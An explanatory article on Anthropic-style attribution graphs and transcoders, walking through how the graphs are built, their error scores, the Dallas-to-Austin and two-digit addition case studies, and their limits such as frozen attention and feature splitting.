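# Where attribution graphs fail on math and creative prompts: error nodes, frozen attention and long outputs

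## How an attribution graph is built, and a factual prompt on which it works

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model took to produce one piece of text, usually a single word, in response to one prompt. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, concepts active inside the model and possible outputs. Each edge has a number showing how strongly one node raised or lowered another node's value. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how the graphs are built, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

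Attribution graphs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Those computations come from training, which adjusts the network's parameters until it predicts text well but leaves no record of how it does so. An attribution graph reconstructs part of the computation for one prompt. Some graphs are clear enough to test and confirm, while others explain very little, and prompts about mathematics and creative writing supply good examples of both. A graph leaves part of the computation unexplained, takes the model's attention to different parts of the prompt as given, and covers only a single prompt, and a long answer would need more graphs than anyone can read. These four weaknesses come up repeatedly, and all of them follow from how the graph is built.

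### Tokens, layers and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a sentence, it adds one of these tokens to the sequence, runs again on the longer sequence, and repeats.

The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps at each token position. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score (a logit) for each possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

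MLP layers and attention layers do the adding. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within one token position, using large collections of artificial neurons. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head has a QK circuit, which sets the attention pattern, the weights that fix how much each position receives from each earlier one. It also has an OV circuit, which determines what information moves between those positions.

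Most neurons make poor units for this diagram because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network, with far more units, to imitate the MLP layers. A penalty during training keeps nearly all of these units at zero on any given token. Researchers call these units features, and a person can often name one by reading the passages of text on which it is most active. The names are approximate. For example, one of the features that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

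A network trained in this way is a transcoder. It predicts what an MLP layer will put out from what goes in, so it can take over the layer's job. (A sparse autoencoder, the better-known relative, only re-describes the activity at one point in the model.) Anthropic's papers use a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ. The activations of the features at that layer are

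a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

where E(ℓ) is the encoder, a matrix with one row for each feature. Multiplying a row by x(ℓ) measures how much of that feature's pattern the stream contains. JumpReLU passes the resulting number on if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The CLT then estimates the output of the MLP at layer ℓ by adding up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

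ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Each D is a decoder matrix that turns feature activations into a change in the residual stream. A per-layer transcoder, the simpler design, keeps only the last term. Training minimizes the squared distance between ŷ(ℓ) and the true MLP output y(ℓ), summed over layers, plus the sparsity penalty. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

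### From a replacement model to a graph

Replacing the MLP outputs with the CLT's estimates gives a replacement model. It runs like the original, including attention, but uses features instead of neurons. It is a mediocre copy because a small error in an early layer affects every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, using test tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Their best replacement model ranked the same token first in half of the cases.

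Half is too few for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, MLP outputs and normalization denominators (the numbers the model uses to rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it). Then they run the CLT version using the recorded attention patterns and denominators instead of computing new ones. At every token position and layer, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate. This difference becomes an error node in the graph. An error node has outputs, because the missing piece affected later layers, but it has no inputs and no interpretation.

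Freezing the attention patterns helps make the effect of one feature on another linear. As an invented example, suppose a head at the last token of a prompt gives 0.7 of its attention to the word "Dallas". With the pattern frozen, whatever is at "Dallas" reaches the last token multiplied by 0.7 and by the head's fixed OV matrix, so doubling a feature there doubles its contribution. In the real model, the 0.7 itself depends on the residual stream. Doubling the feature might change it to 0.8 or 0.3, and no single number would describe the feature's effect on the last token. The normalization denominators are frozen for the same reason, since they depend on everything in the stream. The remaining nonlinearity, inside the MLPs, is now in the features' own thresholds, so a path from one feature to the next doesn't pass through it. Error nodes are constants for the prompt, and adding a constant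 keeps a sum linear.

Every edge is then a simple product:

edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

a(s) is the activation of the source feature on this prompt. The weight w(s→t) is the sum of all the linear paths from the source's decoder to the target's encoder, both directly along the residual stream and through the OV circuits of frozen attention heads. If the source has activation 2 and the weight is 1.5, the edge is 3. The edges into a feature sum exactly to the value that is compared with its threshold, so the graph gives a complete list of what activated each active feature and by how much, including error nodes. The graph starts with token embeddings and error nodes, has features in the middle, and ends with output nodes. It includes output nodes only for the most likely next tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

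The local replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly because the error nodes guarantee the match. The match is therefore almost no evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way. A transcoder that returned zero everywhere would match just as well, because the error nodes would contain the whole of every MLP output. Even a transcoder with small errors could produce the right numbers through a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

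One example shows how this could happen. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders contains Copenhagen and Denmark features that activate one another through successive layers. In the CLT's graph for the same prompt, the Copenhagen features collapse into the first layer and the back-and-forth disappears. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model does go back and forth.

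So the evidence has to come from perturbing the original model and comparing the result with the graph's predictions. Over 20 prompts, the team removed each feature in turn and measured the change in downstream features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was a respectable 0.72. A broader test, in which they perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, gave more mixed results. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for short paths between features than for long ones.

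### Two scores, and pruning

Error nodes can hide any amount of computation, so Ameisen and colleagues use two measures of how much they hide. Both take the absolute value of each edge weight, then divide the weights of the edges entering each node by their sum, so that every node's inputs sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the normalized weights along it, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output.

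The replacement score is the share of end-to-end influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of a node's inputs that comes from features and tokens, averaged over the nodes, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more.

In an invented graph with one feature, F, the output node receives 6 from F and 4 from an error node. F receives 5 from a token and 5 from a second error node. When each input is divided by the receiving node's total input, the output gets 0.6 from F and 0.4 from error, and F gets 0.5 from the token and 0.5 from error. The only path from the token to the output runs through F, so the replacement score is that path's strength, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The other 0.7 comes from error, with 0.4 entering at the output and 0.3 entering at F.

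The completeness score is a weighted average of the explained share of each node's inputs, where the weight is the node's influence on the output. The output node has weight 1 and an explained share of 0.6, and F has weight 0.6 and an explained share of 0.5. The score is therefore (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.9 / 1.6, or about 0.56.

The scores differ because the replacement score multiplies along a path. In a chain where every node gets 0.8 of its input from the node before it, completeness stays at 0.8 at any length, while the replacement score after three steps is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, about 0.51. Measured scores seem to follow this pattern. On a prompt that ends "Examiner interviews are available via", a CLT graph and a per-layer graph had nearly equal completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Per-layer graphs tend to have longer paths, averaging 3.7 steps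 against 2.3 for the CLT graph on another of the team's prompts. Raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, which is closer to the measured values than one should expect, since the path lengths come from a different prompt.

Neither score measures whether anyone understands the graph. A feature with a vague or mistaken label counts as explained.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, which is too many to read, so the algorithm prunes it. It ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and by default keeps the most influential ones, which together account for 80% of the total influence. It then ranks the remaining edges in a similar way and keeps those that account for 98% of the remaining influence. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and leaves about one edge in 500.

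Discarding nodes lowers the scores when those nodes are counted as error. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", a threshold of 95% kept 236 nodes, with a completeness of 0.87. The default of 80% kept 55 nodes, with a completeness of 0.70, and 70% kept 27 nodes, with a completeness of 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues chose the default by hand and call it arbitrary.

The last step is manual. A pruned graph often contains several features that play the same role on the prompt, such as three that each respond to the word "digital" in a different context or capitalization. A researcher groups these features into a supernode and draws the edges between groups. The simplified diagrams in published papers show these supernodes. None of the automatic methods the team tried could produce all the groupings it needed.

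### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues first examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answers "Austin". A person would answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might take the same steps while computing a single token, or it might have memorized the answer from similar sentences in training, without going through Texas.

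In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers label "say a capital", because it raises the probability of capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed a "say Austin" group, which makes the model more likely to output "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the intermediate Texas step.

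The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested whether it also holds for Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by changing the activation of groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features nearly unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital" itself, the model continued with words that are not capitals. These results show that the two branches are separate in the original model, as they are in the graph.

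The more telling experiment swaps the Texas features for California ones. The researchers drew a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found features for California where the first graph had features for Texas. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas and nothing in it pointed to California, so a memorized link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the answer. Something in the model takes a representation of a state and produces that state's capital, and changing these features changes which capital it produces. The swap also worked with other places, though for places that are not U.S. states the new features sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

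The steering method guarantees part of this agreement with the graph. It holds the MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer, so within that range the direct effect of one feature on another has to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and treat changes in the model's actual output as the best evidence, so the answer "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than the weakened Texas features.

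The strength of the interventions is another concern. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers clamped them to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism. The swap shows that the Texas route exists and that a strong enough intervention along it can override other influences on the answer. It doesn't show how much of the original "Austin" came through Texas and how much through the shortcut.

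The same structure also appears in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, according to a joint post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model activates Texas features and then "say Austin" features, and here too some paths run directly from Dallas to Austin.

### Why this prompt is easy

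The Dallas prompt suits the method partly because it is only about ten words long, which keeps the graph small enough to read. Its answer is also a single token, and each graph traces back from one token. If the answer were several hundred tokens long, someone would have to choose which ones to trace.

Most important, the CLT had learned features for the intermediate concept, Texas, and a person can recognize them from the passages that activate them. If it had learned none, the Texas step would have gone into error nodes, and the graph would have shown Dallas, Austin and an unexplained influence between them. The size of the errors varies a good deal with the prompt.

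Attention causes little trouble here either. The graph takes as given that information from "Dallas" reaches the end of the sentence, and few readers will feel cheated by that, since the interesting question is what happens to the information. Ameisen and colleagues say that they picked case studies with this property, and that on many other prompts frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless". (QK attribution, a later addition to the method, tries to explain the attention patterns themselves.)

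The prompt is also easier to analyse because anyone can guess the middle step beforehand. A researcher who expects Texas can label quickly, but may also see Texas where it isn't. Lindsey and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their labels and groups before they measured the effects of steering. Labelling is much harder on a prompt where nobody knows the intermediate steps in advance.

The only figure for how often prompts turn out this well is an informal estimate by Lindsey and colleagues. They estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and add that the share is hard to quantify precisely. They don't define "satisfying", and they chose the prompts themselves, so the figure is little evidence of the rate in ordinary use of the model. It is still useful because the published cases can't be used to estimate a success rate. The researchers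 call those cases successes and a biased sample, and say that even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published cases show that a mechanism exists somewhere in the model, but not how common it is or what a graph would show on another prompt.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also report that error nodes in open models are in many cases so prevalent that researchers cannot trace the important circuits.

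### Open tools and models in 2026

Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, so outside researchers build their graphs for open models. The usual tool is circuit-tracer, a free library that computes and displays graphs and runs steering experiments. Anthropic credits it to participants in its Fellows program, working with Decode Research. The tool also runs in a browser on Neuronpedia, where users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint post. The library's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, gives the same pruning defaults as Anthropic's paper, 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, and lists ready-made transcoders for five model families.

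| Model family | Parameters | Transcoders available |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (Google) | 2 billion | per-layer, and cross-layer in two sizes |
| Gemma-3 (Google) | 270 million to 27 billion | per-layer, through a slower experimental backend |
| Llama-3.2 (Meta) | 1 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen-3 (Alibaba) | 0.6 to 14 billion | per-layer |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 20 billion | cross-layer |

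Most transcoders available for open models are per-layer, which leads to longer paths and lower replacement scores than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) give. CLTs take more compute to train because every feature needs a separate decoder for each later layer. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) offer an open library for training them in *CLT-Forge*. They trained a CLT on Llama-3.2 1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 processors. For that model and the older GPT-2, they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. These scores are well above the examples in Anthropic's paper, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer transcoders are better.

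Researchers use the open transcoders for more than attribution graphs. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin mapped which features from Gemma Scope 2, a set of transcoders for Gemma-3, tend to be active together.

Draye and colleagues list frozen attention among the limitations of their graphs. Some tools now generate graphs that include attention, such as a release announced by Neuronpedia (2026) and built with the research group OpenMOSS.

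## Adding 36 and 59: one prompt's trace against a general method of addition

Two-digit addition is a harder test for an attribution graph than the capital of Texas. A single rule covers every pair of numbers, so a good explanation of one sum ought to carry over to the others. It is also easy to check, because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and a researcher can run the model on all of them. Ameisen and colleagues did so with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gets these sums right every time. They began with a graph for one prompt, "calc: 36+59=". (The prefix is there for their 18-layer research model, which adds better with it.)

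### Two rough answers that combine into an exact one

The model writes "95" as a single token. Most of the features of interest are active at the "=" sign, after attention has brought information about both numbers there. "Add" features respond to a property of one number, such as ending in 9. Lookup features respond to a pair of properties, one from each number. "Sum" features respond to a property of the answer.

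One path through the graph computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a lookup feature that the researchers write as "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit. That feature activates another for sums ending in 5. In effect, the model has memorized the addition table for single digits.

Another path estimates the size of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues describe a feature for "add something near 57" that feeds a lookup feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The labels differ slightly from the actual numbers because the features are broad. The one for numbers near 57, for example, is also active for 59. A third path, of medium precision, narrows the range further.

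Many numbers are near 92 and many end in 5, so no single path determines the answer, but 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The paths meet in a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95, and together they lead the model to output "95".

Nothing in this trace resembles carrying the 1. Yet when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. They also traced the "95" in that conversation and found the same features as before. They attribute this mismatch to training: a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating descriptions in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic by a separate route. The graph therefore supplied information that the model's own account did not, which is a fair argument for the effort of building one.

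### What happened when the researchers suppressed a digit

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting each group of features in Haiku to the negative of its original value. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit path, including the "_6 + _9" lookup feature and the feature for sums ending in 5, but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the two numbers weakened the size path and did not affect the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the two paths are separate in the original model.

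The model's answers are harder to interpret. With "ends in 6" suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, and with "ends in 9" suppressed, it answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 (9 + 9 = 18) but not the 1 (6 + 6 = 12), and Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into such patterns. The tens digit stayed the same in both answers, which fits the claim that it comes from somewhere other than the last-digit path, but the results don't explain what determines the last digit when one of the inputs is suppressed.

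Two further tests bear on how the paths combine. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" lookup features spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if the model retained the sum's rough size but lost its last digit. Suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread the answers over a wider range, which the researchers suggest may come from the features for sums near 92.

### Why the sum takes two steps

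The model needs lookup features because a feature for "the sum is 5" can't read the two numbers directly. Ameisen and colleagues show this with an argument they call the parallelogram constraint.

Before its threshold applies, a feature's value is a sum of its inputs. If it reads the two numbers a and b separately, that value has the form

p(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

where u(a) is the contribution of the first number, v(b) that of the second, and c a constant. Now take two sums that equal 5, namely 1+4 and 2+3. Adding up the terms gives

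p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

If both values on the left are above the threshold, at least one value on the right must be too. The feature therefore also fires on 1+3 or 2+4, which equal 4 and 6, so it isn't a feature for "the sum is 5".

A lookup feature avoids the problem. In an invented example, "the first number ends in 6" and "the second number ends in 9" each contribute 1, and the threshold is 1.5, so the feature fires only when both are true. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can then take input from many lookup features (6 and 9, 7 and 8, and so on) and fire when any one of them does.

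The constraint also applies to the model's own neurons, which pass a sum of inputs through a nonlinearity. Haiku itself must therefore use some intermediate step, however the transcoder represents it. That step may or may not be a table of digit pairs, and other researchers have described it quite differently.

### A trace of one sum

Strictly, the graph for 36+59 implies nothing about 47+28. It includes only features that were active on the prompt, so it contains the "_6 + _9" feature but not the one for 7 and 8. The edge strengths also depend on this prompt's activations and attention patterns. In their joint post, Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". Such a graph can show how a model computes 57+39, but it can't directly show how the model computes x+y, let alone how it judges a sum that someone else has written down.

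Separate evidence suggests that the parts are general. Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text and found the "_6 + _9" feature active well outside arithmetic problems. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period had begun at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was probably 45. It was also active in academic citations, just before the model predicted the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

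A graph for the *Polymer* citation contained five features also seen in the simple sums, alongside others for journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the "_6 + _9" features with "_9 + _9" features, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in the digit that 9 + 9 requires. This result is clearer than the 98 in the suppression test because the choice of replacement determined the expected digit in advance.

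The same kind of feature can also serve as an intermediate step. For "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku completes with 27, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9". When other features signal a longer calculation, the 4 + 5 features also feed the features that produce 27. The graphs don't explain how the model recognizes that a citation or a table calls for addition.

### What it took to get from one sum to many

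An attribution graph traces only one prompt, so to describe addition in general, Ameisen and colleagues also ran "calc: a+b=" for every a and b from 0 to 99 and recorded each feature's activation at the "=" sign. They plotted each feature's activations on a 100-by-100 grid, called an operand plot, with a on one axis and b on the other. A feature that depends on the sum appears as a diagonal stripe, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A feature that depends on last digits appears as a regular grid of points.

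For two-digit addition, an operand plot completely describes what a feature responds to. The usual method, reading the passages of text that activate a feature most, was much less reliable. From text alone, the researchers had mistaken a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because a 5 tended to follow it, and they had struggled to tell apart approximate features with different ranges. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, if labels go wrong in arithmetic, where everyone agrees on the categories, they are presumably worse for something like the many shades of refusal, for which no operand plot exists.

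The plots show what each feature does on its own. To find out how features connect on every sum, the researchers turned to global weights, connections between features that don't depend on the prompt. *Circuit Insights* (2025) sets out the idea for per-layer transcoders. The direct effect of one feature on another, at the same token, is a product of two factors:

a(s) × (d(s) · e(t))

As in the edge formula, a(s) is the source's activation. The other factor is the dot product of the source's decoder d(s) and the target's encoder e(t). It measures how well the source's output aligns with the input the target reads, and it is the same on every prompt. With a cross-layer transcoder, d(s) is the sum of the source's decoders for all the layers between the two features.

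Attention patterns change with the prompt, so this weight leaves out anything that attention moves between tokens. This is tolerable for addition because much of the interesting computation happens at the "=" sign.

Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and examined the global weights among them. Most of the connections made sense given the operand plots. For example, features for outputting a number ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The graph for the single prompt had shown only one of these inputs. For the 18-layer model, whose features were of the same kinds but less precise, they published a map of the 2,931 features most prominent on these prompts.

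The result is an account of how the transcoder's features add any two numbers below 100 in a single prompt format. It required 10,000 runs of the model and a problem whose two inputs fit on a two-dimensional grid, and few other tasks can be laid out this way.

### Connections that never matter

The restriction to addition features was necessary because global weights are generally hard to interpret. For example, Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes game names in the 18-layer model, and many had no clear relation to games.

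They attribute this to interference. A transcoder has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. (A plane has room for two perpendicular directions, and any third overlaps with at least one of them.) Any overlap between what one feature writes and what another reads produces a nonzero weight. If the two features are never active on the same text, that weight can be large and still have no effect on what the model does.

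To see how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 features from their addition graphs and checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active together in that text. The researchers treat this as suggestive rather than conclusive, since the sample may have missed the rare text on which a connection matters.

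Their partial remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × mean( a(s) a(t) ) / mean( a(t) )

V(s→t) is the global weight, and the means are over a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation. For the game feature, many more of the top connections made sense after this correction. Links to another game-name feature and to an ultimate frisbee feature stayed near the top, while many links to unrelated concepts dropped out.

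Some invented numbers show what the correction gets right and wrong:

| Source feature | Global weight | Average activation with the target | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, never active with the target | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, sometimes active with it | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| C, very active with it | 0.1 | 40 | 4 |
| D, always silences the target | −5 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly removes A, but it now ranks C above B even though C's connection is twenty times weaker. Ameisen and colleagues found tiny global weights with large TWERA values. In such cases, the measure reflects which features occur together more than how they are connected. Losing D is a worse problem. D matters a great deal because it keeps the target switched off, but this also means the two are never active together, so TWERA removes D along with A.

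### Lookup tables or rotating dials

Other researchers have studied addition in language models without transcoders, and their accounts differ from one another. Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons and proposed that models add with a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to some pattern in the two numbers and promotes the answers that fit it. The correct answer emerges because it satisfies the most heuristics. Ameisen and colleagues found much the same in Haiku. Almost none of their features represented the full answer before the last few layers. They also describe how the heuristics connect to each other, so they call this a "graph of heuristics".

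Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), started instead from how a model represents numbers, and found that the representations lie roughly on a helix. Part of the representation tracks a number's size, and other parts are circular, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On this account, the model adds by rotation. On a dial with ten marks, 36 points to 6, and adding 59 turns the dial nine marks, to 5. Each dial favours the answers consistent with its period, and only the correct sum is favoured by all of them. When the researchers kept only the part of the representation that fits this description, the model retained much of its performance.

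In the joint post, Lindsey and colleagues take the contrast with the helix as evidence of a fault in their own method, writing that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in a model's representations. Training rewards a transcoder for accuracy and sparsity, but not for preserving geometry. A transcoder could, for example, cut the dial into ten segments and assign a feature to each. The features would still identify the digit, but they would lose the fact that 6 lies next to 7 and that adding 9 is the same turn from any starting point. One rotation would become a table with an entry for every pair of digits, and that table could give the right output on every prompt while misrepresenting how the model adds.

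The two accounts overlap. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their last-digit and rough-size features look like high- and low-precision versions of the dials. Some of their features also have operand plots similar to those of neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe as combinations of waves. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics that respond to narrow patterns by studying neurons, so such heuristics can't be purely a product of transcoders.

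The helix doesn't cover every feature either. Haiku's graphs include features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, and no combination of periodic waves describes these features well. Ameisen and colleagues consider this consistent with the helix being an approximation that leaves some error. They also acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some less important periodic features may be side effects of the circular representation.

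The steering results don't show whether the model looks up 6 and 9 in a table or turns a dial nine marks from 6, because suppressing "ends in 6" should disrupt the last digit either way. A test would need a case in which the two methods give different answers, and the published interventions weren't designed to find one.

### A mechanism that was already known

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on a problem where they could compare the results with earlier work. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had worked out part of how GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. They found neurons that suppress years below the starting year and promote years above it, with a boundary that moves with the starting year.

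Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features for the same model, and a graph for the 1711 prompt. The researchers selected the most influential features from that one graph, then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and measured how much each feature raised or lowered every possible two-digit ending.

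Some features looked like parts of a greater-than mechanism, but few had the boundary that Hanna and colleagues found, which moves with the starting year. One of the most influential features promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted endings between 10 and about 30. A third contributed only when the starting year was 11. Goodfire's researchers compare such features to special-case lookups and suspect that other prompts would reveal many more, each covering a small range.

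A few influential features seemed largely unrelated to the task. One promoted even endings after odd starting years. In ordinary text it was active before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposition in general. Another favoured small numbers after small starting years, roughly the opposite of what the task requires.

This is what shattered structure would look like if the neurons follow a smooth rule and the transcoder's features cover it in patches. But the result may also come from how the neurons and features were chosen. Hanna and colleagues chose neurons using statistics from many prompts, while Goodfire chose features from one prompt and then picked out the clearest or most interesting by hand. A feature that responds only to 11 will rank high on a prompt about 1711. Goodfire's researchers say that combining scores over several prompts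 might remove some of the distractions and leave a cleaner circuit. They also found features whose effects on this task didn't match the text that activated them most, and couldn't explain why.

### Features narrower than the concept

The same difficulty occurs outside arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. But every candidate was active on only some of the prompts, perhaps because each represents a particular kind of context in which "during" comes next.

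In feature splitting, a transcoder divides one concept among several narrower features. Absorption is a related problem in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, the general feature may then represent U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles.

Ameisen and colleagues found that features became less general as the transcoder grew. Enlarging the transcoder is also the obvious way to reduce reconstruction error, so a researcher who wants less of the computation hidden in error nodes has to accept features that apply to fewer prompts. Grouping features into supernodes compensates for this within one graph, but it makes graphs harder to compare, since different members of a group may be active on different prompts. One proposal is to train transcoders with both broad and narrow features, following the "Matryoshka" design that several research groups have tried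 for sparse autoencoders.

Splitting also makes it hard to tell what the model itself is doing. According to the joint post by Lindsey and colleagues, when models rhyme with "bent", they appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as dedicated "-ent" features. The model may combine several imperfect clues, as it seems to in addition, or it may have a single representation of the sound that the transcoder has split up.

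Attribution graphs can differ between prompts even when the mechanism is shared. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 were pruned from at least one graph because they weren't influential enough on that prompt.

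A node-by-node comparison of the pruned graphs would therefore underestimate what the three computations have in common. Steering showed more of this overlap. The researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, and the model then produced a synonym of "small" in the correct language for each of the three prompts. To get this result, they had to set the new features to six times their normal activation.

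### Combining evidence from several prompts

In the joint post, Lindsey and colleagues propose two ways to move beyond tracing one prompt at a time. Researchers could automatically merge graphs from many related prompts, or train replacement models that preserve the relations between inputs, such as the order of digits around a circle.

TWERA already merges attribution graphs in a crude way. Ameisen and colleagues note that a close relative resembles an average of all the attribution graphs over a large body of text, though only for connections within one token position. Deng and Jin's map of co-active features also pools many prompts, but two features can be active together without either affecting the other.

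A more modest approach keeps each graph separate and uses other prompts to interpret its features. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) starts from a graph for one prompt in Gemma-2-2B. A language model writes four or five related sentences, called probes, and the researchers measure each feature's activation on them. Fixed rules then sort the features by their responses, and features with the same role and name form a supernode.

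One feature in the Dallas graph shows why the extra sentences help. On the original prompt it peaked at the word "is", which suggested that it detected that word. On the probe sentences it peaked at "is", "the" and "as", each time just before the word "capital", so the rules labelled it "say capital". The operand plot works on the same principle but uses 10,000 sums instead of a handful of sentences.

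For the Dallas prompt, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-annotated graph used 21 features in five supernodes and scored 0.70 and 0.30. The automatic graph scored higher partly because it included more features, so the swap experiments are more informative. For prompts about cities in the other 49 states, the researchers tried to change the answer to Austin by suppressing that state's supernodes and activating those from the Dallas graph. This worked for 40 states with the automatic Dallas supernodes and for 38 with the human-annotated ones. Random sets of features of the same size never worked.

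The swaps succeeded 73% of the time over all pairs of states, compared with 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters. These are best-case rates, since Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of supernodes for each pair and searched for a steering strength that worked. The random sets, tested with the same advantages, succeeded at most 8% of the time in any domain.

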